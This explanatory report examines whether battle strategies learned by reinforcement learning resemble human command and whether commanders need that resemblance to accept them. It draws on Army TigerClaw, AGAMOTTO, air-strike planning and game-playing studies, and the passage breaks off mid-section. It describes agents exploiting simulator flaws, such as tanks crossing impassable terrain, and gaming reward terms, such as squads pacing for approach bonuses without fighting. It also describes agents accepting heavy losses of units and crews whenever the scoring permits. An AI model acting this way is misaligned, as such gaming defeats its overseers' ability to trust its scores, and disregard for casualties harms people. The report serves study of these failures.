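# Are battle strategies learned by reinforcement learning human-like, and must they be for commanders to accept them?

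## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Military researchers use this method to train artificial commanders, which are agents that give the orders to one side in a simulated battle. Nobody tells these agents how to fight, so the strategies they learn may or may not resemble what an officer would do.

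In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory trained two artificial commanders. One slightly outscored a human player, and the other beat a commander built from doctrinal rules. They left open "how human-like the strategies learned are" and, if likeness is needed at all, "how human-like they need to be". They also worried that the agents would sacrifice units if that raised the final score, "which may not be an acceptable decision for a human commander".

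There are two questions here: whether battle strategies learned by reinforcement learning are human-like, and whether they must be for commanders to accept them. Both answers depend on what "human-like" means, and it has at least four meanings here. The second answer also depends on what a commander is supposed to do with the agent.

### A small battle

Suppose a Blue force has to take a bridge from a Red force before nightfall, because a Blue brigade must cross the river in the morning. Blue has a tank company, an infantry company, a scout platoon and a battery of guns. (A platoon is about thirty soldiers; each company here has three platoons.) Red has dug in around the end of the bridge on Blue's side of the river. A road leads straight to the defenders, and a longer track leads through a wood to their flank.

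Blue's commander sends scouts up both routes. Her infantry will attack along the road to pin Red in place, while the tanks take the track and strike Red's flank with the guns in support. This is a course of action, meaning one candidate plan for carrying out a mission. Her staff would normally draw up several and compare them.

Her superior dictated none of it, but he gave her his commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end. In this case, she must take the bridge intact by nightfall, with enough force left to hold it until morning. Under the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), the intent also sets the limits within which a subordinate may use her own initiative. Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over the forces assigned to her.

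Her plan is orthodox. The same manual gives a frontal attack with heavy casualties, made to hold the enemy in place while other forces envelop him, as an example of a risk that can be worth taking. Orthodox here means consistent with doctrine, an armed force's published principles and standard methods for fighting. In *ADP 1-01*, its guide to doctrine, the U.S. Army describes doctrine as "authoritative" but says it requires judgment and is not a catalogue of answers. A few parts must always be followed, including the laws of war and the measures that stop units from firing on their own side. Most of the rest is advice, and the Army warns that a force that always applies it the same way becomes predictable.

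Doctrine also changes. The U.S. Army revised its main operations manual in March 2025 and now tells units to make contact with the enemy using "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. Army updates doctrine across force to integrate drone lessons*. An agent that opened the bridge battle by sending drones up the road instead of scouts might have looked odd a few years earlier.

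Blue's staff could test the plan in a wargame or in a simulator. Goecks and colleagues use "wargame" for a largely manual game that officers play, with rules and data, to train or to plan, and "simulator" for fully automated software meant to compute realistically how a battle would turn out. *Joint Publication 5-0*, the US joint planning manual, defines a wargame as involving decisions by people, so two agents fighting each other would not count as one. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a dissertation on combat agents, allows a "comparable intelligent, adaptive computer AI" to make the decisions instead of a person. This report is largely about how comparable that AI has to be.

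### How the agent learns

An agent now controls Blue. At each step, say every five minutes of simulated time, the simulator gives the agent a description of the state: the Blue units' positions, strength and ammunition, the time, and any Red units Blue can see. The agent chooses an action, such as moving the tanks down the track or firing the guns. The simulator works out the consequences and returns a new state and a reward.

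The reward comes from the reward function, a scoring rule that the designers write beforehand. For the bridge, suppose they award 10 points for taking it and 1 for each Red platoon destroyed, and deduct 2 for each Blue platoon lost. This function is a crude substitute for the commander's intent, but it is the nearest thing the agent has. It doesn't reward holding the bridge until morning unless somebody adds a term for that. In *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, an account of the same Army project, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) planned to add rewards drawn from the commander's intent, so that units would stay together as teams and behave in ways a military expert would find reasonable.

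The agent learns a policy, which Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, describe as a mapping from each state to a probability of selecting each possible action. At the start the probabilities are close to arbitrary, so Blue acts almost at random. Over thousands of battles, training raises the probability of actions that led to good totals and lowers the probability of actions that led to bad ones.

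The total that matters is the discounted return. Write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Then the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The next reward counts in full, and every further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. Since battles involve chance, the agent maximises the expected value of $G_t$, its average over the ways things might go.

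The discount factor can change how an agent fights. Suppose Blue can take the bridge only by sending the scout platoon up the road to draw Red's fire. Losing the platoon subtracts 2 points immediately, and taking the bridge adds 10 points twenty steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those 10 points are worth about 8.2 now, so the sacrifice nets 6.2 and the agent sends the platoon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth only about 1.2, so the sacrifice nets −0.8 and the agent stays put if doing so scores zero. The two agents differ only in a number the designer set. Goecks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Boron and Darken in which changing the discount factor changed which classical principles of war the agents' behaviour followed.

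Twenty steps is a long wait for a reward, and Blue gives many orders in between. Which of them earned the bridge? Most algorithms approach this problem, known as credit assignment, by also learning a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from each state under the current policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The value of a position is the next reward plus the discounted value of the position that follows. If the tanks reach the edge of the wood unseen, the estimated value jumps long before anyone takes the bridge, and the algorithm gives some of the credit to the order that sent them there.

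Red needs a policy too. The designers can script one, in which case Blue learns to beat that particular script, or they can use self-play, where the agent fights copies of itself and both sides improve together. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a review for the UK Ministry of Defence, use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a problem with self-play. An agent whose opponent favours rock learns paper, the opponent then learns scissors, and the two can keep cycling through the same moves without getting any better. The usual remedy is to keep a collection of past opponents and continue training against all of them.

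This basic loop does not require examples of humans fighting. Some designers add records of human behavior, but training on reward alone pushes an agent to act like an officer only where doing so scores well.

### Two other kinds of artificial opponent

Most combat simulations still use scripted opponents. A programmer, usually with advice from officers, writes rules such as "if the enemy is within range and own strength is above half, attack; otherwise withdraw". The resulting behaviour comes from people, but it can be dull and brittle, and it does not improve unless somebody rewrites the script. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* credits scripting with "believable and doctrinal behaviors" but faults its rigidity in situations its programmers did not foresee.

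A language model asked to play Blue's commander has been trained differently. Its developers first train it to predict human text, so its plan for the bridge draws on what people have written about war. They usually add reinforcement learning later, but this rewards answers that raters or automatic checks score well, and rarely rewards winning this kind of battle. The model's plan will probably read like a staff officer's, but that doesn't show it would work. Evidence about language models also doesn't apply directly to agents that learned by fighting.

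### Four meanings of "human-like"

Writers on the subject tend to run several ideas together. Goodman and colleagues, for instance, put human-like play and obedience to doctrine under one heading. It helps to pull them apart:

- *Same decisions.* In a given situation, the agent picks the action that a person picked.
- *Same style.* Over a whole battle, the agent's tempo, scouting, massing of force and use of reserves look like a person's, even where single choices differ.
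- *Conformity to doctrine.* The plan fits the published principles of the force that the agent is playing.
- *Same values.* The agent trades lives, ground, time and risk at roughly the rates that a commander would accept.

In the bridge example, an agent could meet all of these criteria for being human-like except making the same decisions as the officer. It might send the tanks up the road and the infantry through the wood, disagreeing with her on almost every order. But it would still scout first, pin Red in front and strike from the side, and it would lose about as many people as she would have. Few of her colleagues would find the plan strange.

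A second agent moves its tanks in and out of Red's range, a few hundred metres at a time, for three hours, until Red runs out of ammunition. Blue then moves onto the bridge without a casualty. This agent is at least as careful as the officer about losses, but it fights in a way that a tired human crew would not keep up.

A third agent follows the officer's plan exactly, including the pinning attack and flank march, but continues the infantry's attack until all three platoons are lost. It loses 6 points for the platoons and gains 10 for the bridge, so it still comes out ahead. Doctrine doesn't determine whether those losses are acceptable, because it leaves commanders to balance protecting the force against the risks of the mission. The agent conforms to doctrine but fails on values. It has probably ruined the mission too, because the intent required enough force to hold the bridge overnight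 and the reward function did not.

The hardest case is an agent that gives the same order as the officer nineteen times out of twenty, but on the twentieth sends thirty scouts up the road as bait. It would score 95 per cent on the easiest measure, the share of decisions that match, but that score doesn't reflect the danger to the scouts.

People also fail these tests of human-likeness. A lieutenant who panics and rushes every unit down the road is acting like a human but ignoring doctrine, and two competent majors would attack the bridge differently. The U.S. Army holds that officers can share a view of a problem without choosing identical solutions, and that agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on the method. Requiring an agent to make the same decisions as a human is therefore a stricter standard than the Army sets for its own commanders. A claim that an agent is or isn't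 human-like is incomplete unless it is clear which sense of the term is meant and which humans the agent is being compared with, whether Blue's officers, Red's officers or the writers of a manual.

### Acceptance, trust and delegation

Acceptance means that the officer reads the agent's plan and uses it. If she lets the agent give orders without approving each one, she is delegating. Trust is her expectation that the agent will do well where she cannot check, and it is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability.

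Accepting a plan, trusting the agent that made it, and delegating to that agent can each occur without the others. A commander may accept the plan with no trust in the agent, because she has checked every line or because the deadline has come and she has nothing better. She may trust the agent and still not delegate, since there are some decisions commanders are not allowed to delegate. She may also delegate without much trust when events move faster than she can approve orders. An experiment on one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

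Current American practice, as far as the Army has described it publicly, is at the acceptance end. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to sort sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviewed the nominations and decided whether to fire. Those models recognise targets and do not plan battles, but a commander would review and decide on an agent's proposed courses of action in the same way.

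The U.S. Army ties delegation closely to trust. Commanders give more authority to subordinates who have shown competence and whose judgment they trust, and they remain responsible for what those subordinates do. Trust grows out of shared experience and personal character. A common background, education and understanding of doctrine also build trust, and let officers who have never met work together on the first day. The Army manual that describes this is about soldiers, so applying it to software is an extrapolation. If it holds, an agent that fights in an unfamiliar style starts at a disadvantage in earning commanders' trust, even if it scores well.

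*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) argues, by contrast, that senior officers are likely to think alike because they have had such similar training and careers, and that a learning agent is useful because it can offer plans they would not. On that view, training the agent to resemble them would remove much of its usefulness.

There are two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether the strategies agents learn are human-like, in which senses, and compared with whom. The second is whether they must be human-like before a commander will accept an agent's plan, trust it, or let it decide alone.

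## What strategies have learning agents found in military simulations?

Both of the artificial commanders that Goecks and colleagues trained in 2021 fought the fictional battle of TigerClaw, a five-hour exercise that the U.S. Army wrote for its captains' course. A Blue cavalry task force has to cross a wadi, a dry river bed with few crossing points, and defeat a Red mechanised infantry battalion defending the ground nearby. Blue must also seize several objectives so that a division can pass through to the east. Blue is the stronger side, in line with the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs about a three-to-one advantage.

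### TigerClaw in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a commercial science-fiction game in which players normally build bases and raise armies. Goecks and colleagues turned it into a rough model of the TigerClaw exercise. They drew a map to resemble the exercise's desert and replaced the game's units with military symbols, so a "Hellion" became mechanised infantry and a "Banshee" became aviation. They took weapon ranges from public sources and unit speeds from the exercise's orders. They estimated how much damage each unit could deal and absorb, choosing values that would make the fight challenging for both sides.

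The agent trained in 8,000 simulated battles against the game's scripted opponent. It earned points for crossing the wadi and destroying Red units, and lost points for retreating and for Blue losses. The researchers then ran the trained agent 100 times and compared it with an agent that acted at random and a human player who fought 10 battles against the same opponent. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer units.

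Goecks and colleagues report the scores and casualties but not the manoeuvres, so readers can't tell whether the agent fought like the person it outscored. They describe that person only as "a human player", who could have been an officer new to the game or a keen StarCraft player with no military training. Those would be very different opponents, and 10 battles is a small sample against either.

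### TigerClaw in OpSim

The second simulator, OpSim, is a planning tool that the defence contractor Cole Engineering Services built to run inside the Army's command-post software, where staff can use it to compare plans. The agent fought an opponent controlled by rules that military experts had written from doctrine. For each unit, the agent chose from twelve basic actions, such as moving forward, halting, firing and calling for artillery. It trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours, and the researchers then tested its best-scoring version in 100 more.

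Blue lost about 4 units per battle on average under the rule-based commander and 0.4 under the agent. Red's losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4.

Goecks and colleagues report that the agent fought only with its most lethal ground units, the companies equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry fighting vehicles. It kept all its more vulnerable units away from Red.

An officer would mostly not find this strategy strange. The agent used its tanks and Bradleys roughly as they are meant to be used, and few commanders would want their mortars in a direct firefight. The lack of scouts is more likely to bother her, since Army doctrine now favours using small or unmanned units to make contact with the enemy, and this agent used its heaviest companies. It probably had little need to scout because it had fought over the same ground 212,000 times, whereas a real commander gets one attempt. She might also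 distrust a tenfold drop in casualties, especially if she knew that an early version of the agent had driven armour across terrain that was supposed to be impassable.

That is a guess, because the researchers did not ask any officers how they would react. Neither experiment measured resemblance, whether by counting how often the agent and the human gave the same order, comparing their tempo or use of reserves, or having an officer check the agent's plan against doctrine. In OpSim, the researchers could easily have given the doctrinal commander and the agent the same situations and compared their orders. The casualty figures suggest that the two commanders fought differently, but they don't show how differently.

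### How one plan developed

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up in the same simulator, gives the fullest account of a learned battle plan. The researchers gave the agent a revised reward and description of the battlefield, trained it for about a million battles over two weeks, and recorded videos of its play at four points during training.

At the start of training, the agent moved Blue's units in random directions. After 30,000 battles it had learned to destroy Red units with its Apache attack helicopters, but Blue's ground forces still failed to reach their objectives. By 420,000 battles, a tank company was advancing on Red's headquarters and calling for artillery fire as it went. After 950,000 battles, a tank company was taking a northern route, out of Red's sight, to attack Red's artillery as early as possible.

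An Army expert had also written a plan for Blue, which took a different route from the agent's plan and timed the fight at one of the main objectives differently. In 10 test runs of the agent's plan, Blue destroyed the whole Red force and reached its objectives. Blue's losses stayed below 20 per cent and were among the scouts and a tank platoon.

Park and colleagues hoped for strategies as unconventional as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The northern route is much less surprising, because going around an enemy to reach his guns is a standard idea and a staff could easily have proposed that route. The plan is not human-like in the "same decisions" sense when compared with the expert's plan, but it looks fairly human-like in style. The agent at 30,000 battles, however, had found one very good weapon and little else, and few officers would recognise its battle as an attempt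 to carry out the mission. How human-like a learned strategy looks can therefore depend on when training stops.

Two features of the set-up make the final plan harder to interpret. First, the researchers took Blue's objectives from the written operations order and penalised units for being far from them, so the plan partly reflects human choices. Second, Red followed a single plan written by a person and never adapted, so the northern route may be a good way to attack that force in general or only a good response to that one plan. Park and colleagues fixed Red's behaviour because, when both sides learned, each kept changing in response to the other, which complicated the analysis.

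The researchers themselves watched the videos and judged the result "reasonable". Unlike the 2021 experiments, this one included a comparison with a human plan, but the researchers compared routes and timing by eye.

### Have learning agents overtaken people and scripts?

Goecks and colleagues wrote that their agents "can significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines". Four years later, however, Black and Darken (2025) wrote in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* that reinforcement learning in combat simulations for wargaming "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents".

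Some of the conflict comes from the wording of the 2021 claim, which is stronger than the results behind it. The human played only in StarCraft II, where the agent won by a slight margin. The large margin was in OpSim, against a doctrinal rule engine whose strength against a good human player nobody had established. No single agent beat both opponents.

Black and Darken cite a series of studies with ties to the Naval Postgraduate School in California, in which agents did well on small maps and poorly on larger ones. They don't cite the Army's experiments.

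Black tried to solve this problem of scale in his 2024 dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, by giving the agents a chain of command. Commanders, managers and operators each handled a different level of decision, so no single agent had to learn the whole battle. Black notes that this matches how armed forces divide decisions. But he designed the hierarchy himself, so the resemblance does not show that the agents learned to command like officers. Initial tests of the full hierarchy showed no improvement in performance.

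In their 2025 paper, Black and Darken directly compared a learning agent with a script in Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulation in which units move on a board of hexagons. Each side had six or nine units on a 10-by-10 board and scored points for holding cities and damaging the enemy. The learning agent controlled individual units and trained for 10 million steps. They repeated the training five times with different sets of scenarios, then ran 100,000 games for each training run against a scripted opponent.

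The script averaged about −1 against itself, as expected in an even match. The learning agent averaged −603 and did worse than the script in all five sets. A third agent, which used learning to choose where to fight and scripts to do the fighting, averaged 490. Black and Darken report no particular strategy for the losing agent. They say that the script "takes human-like actions" but offer no measurement, which is an example of how loosely researchers in this field use the term. The script compares the two sides' strength to decide whether to attack or defend, moves towards cities and enemies, and picks at random among the targets in range.

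That poor result may simply reflect too little training. The learning agent was still improving when its training ended at 10 million steps, and Black and Darken had not expected it to do well on a board of that size. Park and colleagues trained their agent for 285 million steps, and after 9 million it had learned little beyond the value of helicopters, though steps in different simulators aren't equivalent.

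The tasks also differed. The Army's agents trained and fought in one scenario, with the same forces on the same ground, while Black and Darken's agent had to handle ten randomly generated scenarios in each set. Winning a battle it has fought hundreds of thousands of times is a real achievement for a learning program, but it is a much narrower skill than commanding an army.

Black and Darken's 2025 judgement is probably too strong if taken literally. Goecks and colleagues describe earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who trained an agent to command air defences on a simulated battlefield. It won more often than human experts, both against attackers who always used the same route and formation and against attackers who varied them at random. Neither kind of attacker tried to outthink the defence. A more defensible claim is that no published agent has beaten good human commanders across a wide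 range of large battles.

Weak opponents also make it harder to judge whether a strategy is human-like. If a scripted Red force never exploits a reckless advance, an agent has no reason to learn caution, and its strategy may look strange. This may have little to do with the agent being a machine, since a person who had only ever fought the same script might pick up the same habits.

### AGAMOTTO

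By contrast, the agents in a more recent Army prototype mostly failed to fight. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes the prototype, a planning tool under development at West Point, the U.S. Army's military academy. A squad or platoon leader would enter the terrain, the mission and the enemy's suspected position into software that soldiers already carry. The tool would then either simulate the leader's plan or search for a better one.

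The search has to be quick, so Corbett limited it to six hours, about as long as a small unit has to plan. It ran on a single off-the-shelf computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. In the test battle, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. There were no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The agent knew only its own coordinates and those of its objective.

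Corbett trained five versions. The baseline included a curiosity bonus, which is an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Each of the other four versions changed one setting. All five finished within the six hours.

| Version | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
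| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for squad kills and losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The three highest-scoring versions killed no enemies and took no losses. Only one version killed any enemies, and Corbett had removed the squad's rewards for kills and losses from it. He did not count that version as a success either.

Corbett does not describe the squad's movements, but judging by the scoring rules, the high-scoring squads had probably learned to spend the episode approaching the enemy without ever starting the fight. In the version without curiosity, a squad with no kills could earn positive reward only from a bonus of 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. An episode could last 5,000 steps, so approaching could earn up to 10 points. Corbett's own explanation is that training settled too early on a policy that was better than similar policies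 but far from the best available.

A platoon leader would reject this squad's plan at once, even though the squad appears very careful with lives, because the mission was to destroy the enemy. She wouldn't need to compare the plan with a human one to see the problem.

Parts of the squad's behaviour would look military only because the simulator moved soldiers in standard wedge formations by default. The soldiers could not enter buildings for cover, send a few people ahead to scout a road, or call for artillery. An agent can't learn a human tactic that its simulator leaves out, so a missing tactic in a setting like this is poor evidence about what learning produces.

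Corbett judged the agents by their kills, losses and training time, and concluded that reinforcement learning alone is "likely insufficient" for this job. He proposes starting the training from the leader's own plan instead, but had not yet tested this or run a planned study with human leaders. His result is evidence against learning a battle from scratch in an afternoon on a single computer, but much weaker evidence about what a longer run on better hardware would find.

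### Superhuman play in simpler wars

Outside military simulators, the same basic method has produced agents that beat the best human players in the world. Generals.io is an online game in which each player has a hidden base, called a general, on a grid. Players capture territory, which produces soldiers, and win by taking the enemy's general. Both sides move at once, every half second. The game is an abstract version of war, as chess is, but players see only the cells they own and those next to them.

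Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against itself, with no human games to copy, and its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

The agent then spent two months on the game's public ranking ladder and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

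The agent's results against a large community of opponents are much stronger evidence of skill than ten battles against one unnamed player, but they are weak evidence about style. Straka and colleagues explain that the game rewards feints, surprise marches through the fog and well-timed expansion, but they don't measure how often the agent uses any of them or how its use compares with a strong human's. An earlier agent for the same game became overly aggressive and easy to exploit when it trained on wins and losses alone. The new agent also trained only on wins and losses but ended up on top, so a simple reward doesn't inevitably lead to such crude play.

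The researchers also looked inside the network for signs of recognisable reasoning. Most of the components they examined had no clear interpretation, but one seemed to track the hidden enemy general. After first contact, but before the agent had seen the general, this component pointed to the correct small patch of the board on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance. A strong human player also has to estimate where the enemy general is, so the agent and the person may be solving the same problem, whether or not they make the same moves.

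Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by 15 games to 1, with four draws. The program had first played 163 million games against itself.

These results show that hidden information, bluffing and long delays before a reward do not by themselves make reinforcement learning fail, so they cannot alone explain its poor results in combat simulations. Games still have two large advantages, speed and accuracy. Straka and colleagues' simulator can compute more than 40 million turns per second on one processor, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its moves, whereas Goecks and colleagues managed about 8 million training steps per day in StarCraft II. Straka and colleagues also replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and every cell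 matched the real game on every turn, but no one can run that check on a simulated war.

### The Mindgame tournament

A larger test against military players, the Marine Corps's "Mindgame" tournament, was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against an AI in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. They use Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame that covers conflicts from the end of the Second World War to the near future, mainly at the tactical and operational levels. No results had appeared by early December.

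It is unclear how much this AI, developed by the company Strategy Robot, uses reinforcement learning. The Marine Corps announcement that Harper quotes describes it as using "computational game-theory techniques" and adapting its plans during play, but the quoted description does not mention reinforcement learning. The company's history also suggests a game-theory approach. Simonite (2019), in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon*, reports that Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded it in 2018 to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use. The laboratory's best-known product was Libratus, a program that beat four leading poker professionals in 2017.

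Game-theoretic programs of this kind look for a strategy that an opponent cannot easily exploit. They often search by playing against themselves, so they are not clearly distinct from reinforcement learning. Strategy Robot may also have changed its methods since 2019. Until it describes its current methods, a win in the tournament would show that a machine can beat officers in a detailed wargame, but not that an agent trained on rewards can.

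The tournament could fill two gaps that the Army experiments left. It should pit one AI against many people with military experience, and the software's records could show how each side fought as well as who won. A fair comparison would also need people and the AI to play both sides of each scenario. Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup* describes this arrangement in a separate competition between humans, where each pair of opponents plays two games at once with sides swapped. The TigerClaw experiments had no such control, and their published comparisons with the human player and the doctrinal rules cover only Blue, the stronger side.

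## Why do learned strategies depart from human ones?

A learned strategy depends on what the agent was rewarded for, the simulator it trained in, how heavily it discounted later rewards, and whom it trained with. Any of these can make the strategy differ from what an officer would do.

### Rewards that price losses differently

Every reward function that counts casualties sets how much a life is worth relative to everything else it scores. Corbett published the full list of rewards and penalties for AGAMOTTO's battle between two ten-soldier squads. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points, and each enemy killed earns another 0.45. Each friendly soldier killed subtracts 0.50.

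Suppose the squad kills all ten enemies but loses nine of its own soldiers. Leaving out the small rewards for movement, it scores

$$5 + 10(0.45) - 9(0.50) = 5.0$$

A victory without casualties would score 9.5, and staying put until time ran out would score 0. The agent should therefore prefer a victory with nine deaths to doing nothing. A platoon leader might accept those losses if the enemy squad were about to overrun a hospital, but the agent would accept them whatever was at stake.

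The bonus for approaching the enemy can add up to more points than a victory with nine deaths earns, which is probably why the squads that never fought scored so well. A squad could also collect about 3 points by pacing back and forth for a full episode of 5,000 decisions, because a decision that brings it closer to the enemy earns 0.002 points and one that takes it further away loses only 0.0008. None of Corbett's versions succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted nine deaths to win.

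The rewards in the 2021 TigerClaw experiments were cruder. In StarCraft II, Goecks and colleagues gave 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and deducted 10 for each Blue unit lost, whatever its type. Losing a tank company while destroying a Red infantry company therefore left the score unchanged. In OpSim they again weighted both sides' units equally, at 1 point each, and deducted 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre left to the goal. Ten steps spent 10 kilometres from the goal therefore lowered the score by as much as losing a unit.

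With reward weights like these, an agent can score higher by sacrificing units, which worried Goecks and colleagues. The OpSim agent nevertheless lost very few units. An agent that would accept heavy losses may never incur them if it can find a way to win with fewer.

Heavy losses did appear in a study of simulated air strikes. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. An agent made one decision per mission, choosing among 8,640 plans that combined routes, timing, weapons, decoys and a rule for turning back. One agent only maximised its score, while others also had to respect limits on aircraft losses, fuel and closed airspace. Each agent trained on 8,000 missions across five scenarios, and the researchers repeated the training three times. They tested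 every trained agent on 200 new missions per scenario.

In the Basin Ridge scenario, the target was a long-range air-defence battalion. After one of its three training runs, the agent without limits recommended a plan that lost at least one crewed aircraft in 192 of the 200 tests. The plan averaged 0.54 points, while keeping every aircraft at home would have scored 0.34.

In Basin Ridge, which has six crewed aircraft, the scoring rule penalized the loss of a crewed aircraft less than the loss of an unmanned decoy (about 0.06 versus 0.08). Bagci and colleagues meant the separate limits to protect the crews, but this agent didn't have those limits. None of the 65 attack plans that agents recommended across the study used decoys, and the penalty for losing one may be part of the reason.

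A heavier penalty for losses discourages an agent from sacrificing units freely, but if the penalty is too heavy, the agent learns to avoid fighting. Goecks and colleagues penalised losses and found the penalty hard to balance against the agent's other goals.

Bagci and colleagues had the second problem. Some of their methods raised a penalty whenever an agent broke its limits too often, and one mostly blocked plans that looked risky. In the two hardest scenarios, the limited agents that learned anything useful failed to press the attack in 23 of 30 cases. Yet in each scenario, the agent without limits had found an effective plan that broke no limit in any of its 200 tests.

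Part of the difficulty is statistical. An agent needs at least 59 missions without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5 per cent of the time, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. If its first few attacks go badly, a cautious agent may stop attacking long before it has flown 59 missions.

The right penalty for losing units also depends on the mission. A platoon may be worth losing for a bridge that a brigade needs in the morning, but not for a hill that nobody needs. Commanders adjust for this, but most reward functions fix the penalty in advance.

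### Simulator exploits

The early TigerClaw agent that drove armour across impassable terrain was using a simulator exploit, a behaviour that scores well only because the simulation models the world incorrectly. Much of that battle is about crossing the wadi, so it would be much easier for tanks that could ignore terrain.

The agent learns only from what the simulator returns. When a move that should have failed earns a good reward, such as driving a tank up a slope too steep for it, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. An officer would not try this, because she already knows what a tank can't climb.

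Longer training makes such finds more likely. Suppose one plan in 10,000 happens to trigger a flaw that helps Blue. A staff that compares three plans will almost never meet the flaw. An agent that tried a fresh plan in each of 200,000 battles would meet it about twenty times, and each time the high score would push the policy towards it. More generally, write a plan's simulated score as

$$\hat{v} = v + e$$

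where $v$ is what the plan is really worth and $e$ is the simulator's error. Picking the plan with the highest $\hat{v}$ favours plans with a large $v$, but it also favours plans with a large $e$. The wider the search, the more extreme the errors it can find.

An exploit can't be detected from the score because it looks like progress. Goecks and colleagues report that people often discover such behaviour only by studying the trained policy closely, and they consider visualisation tools essential for this. They also note that learning agents can be useful for finding a simulator's flaws so that its developers can fix them.

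Tanks crossing a cliff are easy to spot on a screen, but it would be much harder to notice an agent relying on artillery that the simulator makes 10 per cent too accurate, because the resulting plan could look sensible.

### The discount factor

In Boron and Darken's experiment with the discount factor, the agents commanded two or three identical units against one or two defenders that held their ground, on a fully visible map. Depending on the discount factor, the agents learned either mass (concentrating force at the decisive point) or economy of force (using as little force as possible elsewhere). Both are established military principles, so an observer could think either agent had been taught doctrine.

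Boron and Darken worked out the losses with Lanchester's equations, an early twentieth-century model in which each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If Blue has strength $B$, Red has strength $R$, and both fight equally well, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -cR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -cB$$

where $c$ is a constant. It follows that $B^2 - R^2$ stays the same throughout the fight, which strongly rewards concentration. Two Blue platoons that attack one Red platoon together finish with a strength of $\sqrt{4-1} \approx 1.73$, so they lose only about a quarter of a platoon. A single Blue platoon attacking alone would wear itself and Red down to nothing.

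A made-up example shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ could matter. One Blue platoon faces a Red platoon, and a second Blue platoon is five steps away. Destroying Red earns 10 points, each Blue platoon lost subtracts 2, and each fight is assumed to last one step. If the first platoon attacks immediately, it destroys Red but is lost, which earns $10 - 2 = 8$. Waiting and attacking together earns about 9.5, but five steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the joint attack is worth about 9.0 now, so the agent waits and masses its force. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is worth about 7.4, so the agent attacks immediately with one platoon.

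A commander hurries when the mission requires it, for example when she must take a bridge by nightfall. How much an agent hurries depends on a setting that designers often choose because it makes training work well. That setting stays the same whether nightfall is hours or minutes away.

The discount factor, which Corbett set to 0.99, may also have affected his squads. It reduces the 5 points for destroying an enemy squad 500 decisions away to about 0.03, while the bonus for approaching the enemy, if it continued indefinitely, would be worth $0.002 / (1 - 0.99) = 0.2$. From far away, approaching the enemy was therefore worth more to the agent than destroying it. This can't explain why a squad that had already reached the enemy would hold its fire, so Corbett's own explanation, that training settled too early on a mediocre policy, may still be needed.

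### Missing human limits and rules

People in a simulator get tired, want to survive and follow safety rules out of habit, and nobody has to program these limits into them. The best-known case of an agent without these limits comes from air combat, where one program flew one aircraft, so it is evidence about piloting and only indirectly about command.

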